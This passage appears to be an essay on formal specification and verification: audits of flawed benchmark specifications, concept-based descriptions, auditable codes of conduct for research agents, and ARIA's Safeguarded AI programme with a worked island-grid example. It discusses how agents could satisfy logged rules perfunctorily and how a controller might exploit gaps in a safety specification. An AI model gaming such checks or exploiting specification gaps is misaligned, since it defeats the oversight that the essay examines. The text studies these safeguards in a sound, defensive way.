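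Another option is to have a different model review the specification. In the Clever audit, Claude marked 81 entries as flawed, 80 for their specification and one for a helper function. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 worked separately, and at least one of them blamed the specification in 77 of the 81. Models from different companies can evidently catch each other's mistakes and those of humans, but they are less likely to catch a misreading they all share.

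### Whether only the user can settle it

Lahiri says that the user is the only oracle for the correctness of a specification. The Clever audit is a good test of this claim because it sorted the disagreements by cause.

Of the 80 flawed specifications, 48 contained mistakes in the use of Lean. The most common, in 15 problems, was writing "and" where the author needed "if … then". Half of postcondition B states that if a number occurs once in the input, it is in the result:

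∀x (n(x) = 1 → x ∈ result)

With ∧ in place of the arrow, the formula requires every integer to occur once in the input and to be in the result. No finite list contains every integer, so the formula can be rejected without asking the user. *WybeCoder* (2026) reports that models proved 12 of Verina's specifications impossible to satisfy in the same sense. Vero accepts such proofs as evidence of errors in the benchmark, though Ye and colleagues point out that a specification can be satisfiable and still be wrong.

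Another 21 specifications were based on a misreading of the English. The agents could point to a conflict with the description or its examples, and the creators agreed. A written request is evidence of what the user wants, and is often enough to show that a specification is wrong.

Trying to prove a program correct is a less reliable way to expose such flaws. It exposed only about half of the flawed specifications, and Claude's agent proved programs correct against 34 of the others.

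In 13 further entries, the hidden specification was sound but the English allowed another reading, often about inputs at the edge of what the function should handle. Lahiri is right about these entries, since the request does not determine the answer and so somebody has to choose. Guessing is a poor substitute for that choice. When Sosso and colleagues asked Claude to list all the admissible readings of 105 requests, only 15 of the 290 specifications it wrote matched the hidden ones.

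The claim is therefore too strong about detecting errors, but largely correct about choosing between reasonable readings. Even then, the user is an authority on what she wants, not on whether the specification will achieve it. The owner of the call filter can say that she wants quiet, but not how often call centres change their numbers. For a network parser, the published standard is the authority, because a parser that suits its user but misreads other people's messages is useless. Users may also have no answer ready, since someone who asked for the shared elements of two lists may never have thought about repeats until TiCoder asked.

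### Whether users can judge formal statements

If the user has to choose, the options must be in a form she can understand. Even specialists have a poor record of judging formal specifications. Experts rated the faulty "common elements" specification strong, half of Clever's specifications had flaws, and 60 of VeriContest's postconditions were too weak despite expert review. A user who can't program is unlikely to do better with Dafny. Reviewers of a specification for a physical system would also have to judge its model of the system's surroundings.

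Notation can help people check a specification, as when pilots found errors in the TCAS tables after a ten-minute lesson. Examples are even easier to check, and the TiCoder study suggests that developers judge them well. But each example covers only one case, so approving two examples with non-empty lists doesn't determine what should happen with an empty one.

Daniel Jackson and his colleagues at MIT propose writing the specification in terms that users already have. (He is a different person from Michael Jackson, whose account of requirements and shared phenomena influenced the work.) Meng, Namazov and colleagues (2026), in *Making Software Meaningful*, argue that everyone involved with a piece of software should share one description of what it does in its domain of use. The description has four ingredients:

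- *Individuals* are things with a lasting identity, such as a user or a post.
- *Values* are data that people can interpret, such as a name or a phone number.
- *Actions* are events that matter to the people involved, such as registering or posting.
- *Facts* are statements about individuals that actions make true or false.

Each action has a rule stating which facts must be true beforehand and which facts the action changes. For example, registering as "alice" requires that no other user has that name, and afterwards the new user's name is "alice". These rules are preconditions and postconditions, but they describe things a user can see.

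Related actions and facts form a *concept*, such as Posting, Commenting or Notifying. Concepts don't refer to each other, and separate rules connect them. One such rule, slightly simplified, is:

```
when   Commenting: someone adds comment c to post p
where  Posting: the author of p is u
then   Notifying: notify u about c
```

A user can read this and object that she doesn't want notifications about her own comments. The same approach would help with "remove duplicates". If Anna appears twice in a phone's contact list, she is still a contact afterwards under reading A but not under reading B. Almost anyone could choose between those outcomes without a formula.

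Meng and colleagues also use concepts to describe deliberate mismatches. For some years, Facebook gave an angry reaction to a post five times the weight of a "like" when deciding what to promote. The software could have met its specification perfectly while treating a user's anger as a kind of approval. A shared vocabulary makes such a disagreement easy to state, but doesn't give the user any power to change how the platform behaves.

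In 2025, students at MIT built about 80 individual and 20 team projects this way, using language models to generate the code for each concept from its specification. Because concepts are independent, a model needs little context to write one. In some of the researchers' experiments, generating a concept cost less than $0.09, compared with more than $3 for a commercial coding agent. The projects show that developers can work with the method, but Meng and colleagues report no trial of whether ordinary users can find mistakes in such descriptions, which matters more for validation.

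### A code of conduct for AI agents

Meng and colleagues extend the idea to AI agents that work unsupervised. An agent's instructions are usually in loose prose, and its log is a list of software calls that gives little indication of why it made them. They propose a "code of conduct", a short document that names the agent's activities as concepts and states when it may carry out each one. For an agent doing research by editing and running code, one rule is:

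```
when   Editing: the agent applies a change to its working copy
where  Hypothesizing: the agent has formed a hypothesis that supports it
then   Editing: commit the change to the repository
```

The agent can try any change but can keep one only if it formed a hypothesis beforehand. Each hypothesis must include a prediction, which the agent must compare with the result. The log uses the same terms as the rules, so a reviewer can find the rule that permitted each action, or see that no rule did.

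They tried this on three tasks: training a small language model, speeding up a numerical simulation, and designing a semiconductor device with several agents in parallel. All three produced useful results. The log from the training task showed the agent returning to settings without recognising that it had already tried them. In the simulation task, a change made the program faster, but the mechanism the agent had predicted could not explain the improvement. An ordinary log might have recorded only the gain in speed.

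Meng and colleagues draw modest conclusions because the cases were small and each needed its own rules. They found no sign that the rules made the agents less effective, but they don't describe matching runs without the rules.

The code of conduct regulates only what the log can show. The log can show that an agent wrote a hypothesis before each edit, but not the agent's reasons for the edit, so an agent could comply fully by writing a perfunctory hypothesis every time. Comparing the result with a prediction provides a further check, because an agent that writes careless hypotheses will often predict the wrong result, and the log will record each failure.

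## Safeguarded AI: specifying acceptable outcomes in the physical world

A code of conduct limits what an agent does, but people usually care more about the results. An agent running a power grid could follow every rule about which switches it may use and still black out a hospital. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose to prove limits on the results. They call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative assurance that it will stay within such limits. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has backed its Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million to develop the idea.

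### World model, safety specification and verifier

The proposal has three components:

- The *world model* is a formal description of how the AI's surroundings respond to its actions.
- The *safety specification* states which outcomes are acceptable, or how likely the unacceptable ones may be.
- The *verifier* proves or estimates how well the AI meets the safety specification in the world model.

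In the formal version, S is the set of possible states of the world, A the set of actions open to the AI, and O the set of observations it might receive. Π is the set of all policies and M the set of all world models. A world model *m* and a safety specification ψ are then functions:

m : S × A → 𝒫(Δ(O × S))

ψ : Π × M → [0, 1]

The first line means that for each state and action, the model gives a set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state. A Markov decision process would give only one. The set is useful when nobody knows the exact probabilities. If engineers know only that a cable's chance of failing on a given day is between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 1,000, the model can include every rate in that range, and the verifier has to allow for the worst. The second line means that the safety specification gives each combination of policy and model a number from 0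 to 1, such as the probability of a blackout. The verifier calculates or bounds this number, and the AI passes if the result is within an agreed range.

In the satisfaction argument W, S ⊢ R, the world model would be W, and the AI's policy takes the place of S. The safety specification is closer to R than to S, because it concerns outcomes in the world. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, engineers can verify only how an AI's outputs relate to its inputs. They could prove, for example, that a chatbot never prints a certain word, but not that its advice never injures anyone.

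Each component can be more or less rigorous. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options on three scales. The table shows both ends of each scale and one point in between.

| Component | Lowest level | Intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | Causal models that experts have fully audited | None, because the proof covers every possible world |
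| Safety specification | None | Hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | A complete account of everything people might want |
| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | Automated search for inputs that cause failures | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

The case for proof is strongest when failures must be rare. To show by trials alone, with 95% confidence, that a system fails on fewer than one day in 10,000, engineers would need about 30,000 days without a failure, or 82 years. Simulation is faster, but it also relies on a world model. Trials also support conclusions only about conditions like those tested. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of driverless cars, whose safety record might become misleading if human drivers grew used to them and drove more aggressively around them.

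### A limit on harm compared with doing nothing

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's original thesis, gives a sample specification. Slightly simplified, it is:

P(∃v: Harmed(v) under the AI controller ∧ ¬Harmed(v) under "do nothing") < 10⁻⁴

In words, there must be less than one chance in 10,000 that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Both halves of the formula use the same weather, equipment failures and other chance events, so they compare the same day with and without the AI's actions.

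Dalrymple suggests balancing an electricity grid as a possible application. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an island gets 160 megawatts through an undersea cable. Its grid runs at 50 hertz. If the cable fails, the island's turbines slow down and the frequency starts to fall, at a rate in hertz per second of:

50 × shortfall / (2 × energy stored in the spinning turbines)

If the grid's frequency falls below 49 hertz, automatic equipment disconnects some customers. Batteries can replace the lost power, but only after half a second. The island's operators always keep plenty of turbines running. An AI controller saves fuel by switching some off when the sun is strong.

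| | Existing operators | AI controller in strong sun |
|---|---|---|
| Energy stored in the turbines (megawatt-seconds) | 4,000 | 1,500 |
| Fall in frequency (hertz per second) | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Lowest frequency (hertz) | 49.5 | 48.7 |
| Result when the cable fails | Power stays on | Blackout |

If the cable fails on one day in 1,000 and the turbines are off 5% of the time, the chance of this blackout is 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005 per day. Suppose there are two other causes of blackouts.

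| Event | Chance per day | Existing operators | AI controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cable fails while turbines are off under the AI | 0.00005 | Power stays on | Blackout |
| Evening demand exceeds supply | 0.001 | Blackout | Power stays on |
| A storm brings down the lines | 0.0002 | Blackout | Blackout |

Only the first row counts towards the limit, because in the second the controller prevents a blackout and in the third the same people lose power either way. The total is 0.00005, half the permitted 0.0001, so the controller passes.

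This result is worth little if the model omits something important. For example, a simpler model that represented only whether supply matches demand on average over each minute would leave out the energy stored in the turbines, so switching them off would appear harmless. The verifier could then validly prove that the controller never causes a blackout in the model, even though the controller would cause one about every 55 years on the real island.

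The model must also represent how events are connected. If hot, sunny weather strains the cable, 20% of its failures might happen while the turbines are off. The risk would then be 0.0002, twice the limit. The designers of the A320's braking logic faced a similar problem, because excess speed made both of their conditions for detecting a landing more likely to fail.

"Do nothing" also needs a definition, and here it means that the existing operators carry on as before. If it meant that nobody balanced the grid, everyone would lose power every day. The controller could then never harm anyone who would otherwise have been unharmed, so even a terrible one would pass.

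The formula also does not specify a time period, which matters because a limit of 10⁻⁴ per day allows a 3.6% chance of at least one such blackout in a year. It compares outcomes for individuals rather than totals. If the controller reroutes power in a storm so that the west of the island loses power instead of the east, the same number of households may be affected, but those in the west would otherwise have kept their power. Storm days then count, and the total probability rises to 0.00025, which is over the limit.

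In the hot-weather version, the controller fails even though its overall blackout risk of 0.0004 per day is a third of the existing operators' 0.0012, because the sample specification gives no credit for harm that the AI prevents. Some islanders might accept this rule because they think a machine should not injure one person to spare others, but some would just want fewer blackouts. Somebody has to make this moral choice before the verifier can run.

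### The move to cybersecurity

Dalrymple originally planned to build a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only within agreed limits. Language models would help experts write the world model and the specification, and people would review every change. Other models would train a controller and search for a proof that it stayed within the limits, and a small, verified program would check the proof. In his revised version, a backup controller with stronger guarantees takes over whenever the system cannot verify the main one. He hoped to refute the claim that nobody can formally specify what it means for a system to be safe in the real world.

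ARIA (2024) set aside £5.4 million for a first phase of applications and planned to spend £8.4 million on a second. Nine teams took part in the first phase, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

One project works on the electricity grid. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* explains that Britain will soon have to coordinate millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries, too many for a central computer to direct. As part of this project, *GradMAP* (Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn, 2026) presents a way to train a separate neural network for each device. Once in use, each network uses only its own local readings and doesn't communicate with the others. The training uses a model of the grid's physics to steer the devices towards staying within the grid's limits, but it doesn't prove that they always will. The project also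 showed that AI data centres could help steady the grid's frequency by briefly limiting the power their chips use.

Another team, led by the start-up HASH, works on pharmaceutical supply chains. It interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of their processes and identified the most promising uses for the programme's methods. The two projects have produced controllers and models, which a gatekeeper would need, but not yet a proven limit on harm.

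In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the programme's machine-learning strand, for which it had reserved £18 million, and moved the money to tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs. The tools include a common language for different kinds of world model, and ARIA lists more than 20 theory projects that contribute to it. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says that every leading AI model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations. He concluded that many of the abilities he had planned to fund would soon arrive anyway.

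ARIA then dropped the second phase of physical applications and made cybersecurity the initial focus. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, succeeded Dalrymple as director and published version 2 of the thesis in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann also gives a political reason for the changes. The original plan aimed for an international consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers, but she now thinks a timely consensus is less likely and wants to make society more resilient instead. The programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, adds that the plan had allowed for the possibility that high-risk AI would not become openly available, and that events had ruled this out.

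ARIA's call for cybersecurity proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), stresses urgency, citing Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also argues that software is a good place to begin because a network attacker can only send bits, so if engineers specify every acceptable behaviour and prove that the code stays within it, the attacker has no flaw left to exploit. Its main precedent is the HACMS helicopter tests.

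ARIA has since chosen eight cybersecurity projects and given them £22 million. Under the call's plan, the projects would work in two-month cycles. Each team would spend six weeks building and proving a component, an independent red team would attack it for a week, and everyone would review the results in the last week.

These reasons are sensible, but the change makes the programme a weaker test of Dalrymple's original claim. A firewall's specification mostly defines which messages the code lets through, and its world model doesn't have to include weather or turbines. Ammann still hopes to extend the programme to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature. Until then, seL4 and its successors will be better evidence about verified software than about whether people can specify safety for a working power grid.

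### Whose preferences the specification should express

If AI systems write the proofs and a small program checks them, nobody has to trust the AI systems or read the proofs. But the check doesn't establish whether the island's cable fails independently of the weather, or whether one blackout in 10,000 days is acceptable. Ammann therefore says "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must understand and audit carefully.

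She wants elicitation tools to help people state their goals, including knowledge that is unwritten or spread across several people, and auditing tools to show them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. On the island, an auditing tool might show a resident a storm in which the west loses power instead of the east, and ask whether that is acceptable. TiCoder asks programmers similar questions about inputs and outputs, but a resident's answer may conflict with her neighbour's.

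Suppose the hospital wants a daily risk limit of one in a million, households want one in 10,000, and a factory that would benefit from cheap power accepts one in 1,000. The controller's risk is 0.00005, or one in 20,000, as before. Whether it passes depends on how the islanders combine the three limits.

| Way of combining the answers | Limit | Controller |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest answer | 0.000001 | Fails |
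| Geometric mean | 0.000046 | Fails |
| Median | 0.0001 | Passes |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.00037 | Passes |

Taking the strictest answer gives every group a veto, while taking the median ignores how much more the hospital has to lose. Ammann is also interested in bargaining, which might produce a better result than any of these rules. If the factory paid for a backup generator at the hospital, for instance, the hospital might accept the households' limit.

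ARIA has funded six teams to study how the technology should fit into society. Markus Brill at the University of Warwick is applying social choice theory, the mathematics of combining preferences, to people's views on safety. Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation is working on ways for the public to deliberate over specifications.

In his revised thesis, Dalrymple argues that a method for making AI obey any specification would work equally well for one that ignored some of the people affected. He proposes that diverse groups should decide which risks are acceptable and whether to deploy each system. Dalrymple and colleagues add that outsiders can read and challenge a written specification, which they can't do with goals set through a secret training process. On the island, though, this would help only residents who had the time and expertise to take part.

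Ammann wants specifications to be "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". No verifier can check whether they are, because there is no formal statement of what people would endorse.

### The accuracy of the world model

Dalrymple and colleagues themselves raise the objection that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. They give three replies.

Their first is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If it has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, then a policy that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality over *n* steps with probability at least:

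(1 − ε)ⁿ

This is correct, but it requires a very small ε. The island's controller makes 1,440 decisions a day if it acts once a minute. With an ε of one in a million, the formula guarantees only a 0.9986 probability of success. The remaining 0.0014 is 14 times the entire limit on harm. To keep the model's share of the risk below the limit, ε would have to be less than about 7 in 100 million, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure a value that small.

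They also argue that an AI can carry out a dangerous, complicated plan only if it can predict the world reliably, so if such AI is possible, accurate models must be possible too. This reply is weaker because an AI needs just one plan to work and can correct its mistakes along the way, whereas a proof has to cover everything that might happen. The AI's model of the world might also be in a form no human could audit.

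Finally, they say that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model only makes them explicit. An engineer who tests the island's controller without a model still assumes that next year's cable failures will resemble last year's. This is a good reason to write assumptions down, but doing so doesn't show that they are true.

People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing the things people might do, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the AI to be safe whichever they choose. This avoids having to predict anyone's behaviour, but someone still has to decide what to list. If the list includes every household switching on a kettle in the same second, perhaps no affordable controller can meet the requirement, but whoever leaves that case out has to justify doing so.

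The revised thesis limits early applications to areas where scientists broadly agree on how things work, measurements are good enough, and small differences in starting conditions don't overwhelm predictions. This concedes much of the objection as it applies to open-ended environments.

### Defining harm

"Harm" is vague, and people disagree about borderline cases. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a definition based on a causal model, which states how each variable depends on others and what would change if someone intervened. Each outcome has a utility from 0 to 1, and the model includes a default utility for what people can normally expect. An event causes harm if:

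- it causes an outcome with a utility below the default, and
- some alternative event would have led to a better outcome.

Suppose that having power has a utility of 1, a blackout has a utility of 0.6, and the default is 1. In the storm, everyone loses power, but the controller could have saved the hospital by sending it all the battery power. By this definition the controller harmed the patients, because a better alternative was available. By the sample specification it didn't, because everyone would also have lost power if it had done nothing. The two definitions differ on whether failing to help counts as harm, which philosophers have long debated.

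Whether an outcome counts as harm also depends on the default. If blackouts were so common on the island that its modellers set the default at 0.6, a blackout would never count as harm, even if the controller caused it deliberately.

Dalrymple and colleagues call their definition a starting point and accept that it would be hard to apply in a complex model, but argue that many useful systems don't need a general definition. For example, the specification for a machine that makes DNA could rule out certain pathogens. They also note that most other approaches to AI safety have to formalise what an AI should optimise. AI could help, they add, by finding cases where two proposed definitions give different results.

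A simple proxy for harm may work until an AI starts optimising against it. Dalrymple and colleagues try to reduce this danger by requiring safety specifications that an AI can satisfy completely. A controller can fully satisfy "keep the risk of a blackout below one in 10,000", unlike an open-ended goal such as "make people as safe as possible". But the island's controller is also optimising for lower fuel use, so it will switch off turbines whenever the specification allows. If the specification omits a kind of harm, the controller may well cause that harm in order to produce cheaper power.

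### Reading too much into a guarantee

Someone who hears that a system is "guaranteed safe" may not ask which harms the guarantee covers. In its cybersecurity call, ARIA acknowledges that a specification may be incomplete, that engineers may overlook some kinds of attack, and that assumptions may fail once a system is in use. Its claim that defenders can win excludes social engineering (tricking people), faulty configuration, compromised suppliers and physical side channels. ARIA estimates that purely technical attacks account for only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so most of the losses would remain even if every proof succeeded.

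ARIA addresses this by having the red team look for attacks that the proofs don't cover. For physical systems, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring whether the world still behaves as the model predicts, and switching to a backup if it does not. On the island, a monitor could measure how fast the frequency falls after small disturbances and restart some turbines if it falls faster than expected. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down safely.

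These precautions would catch some false assumptions, but a monitor can react only to what it measures, and on the island a reaction after half a second may be too late. The precautions also do little to prevent misunderstanding by people who never see the model. Ammann wants organisations to be able to exchange proofs without altering what the proofs claim, so that a regulator can tell whether a proof applies to the system under review. For the island's controller, the regulator would also need to know that the limit is per day, that it assumes the batteries respond within half a second, and that "do nothing" means leaving the existing operators in charge.
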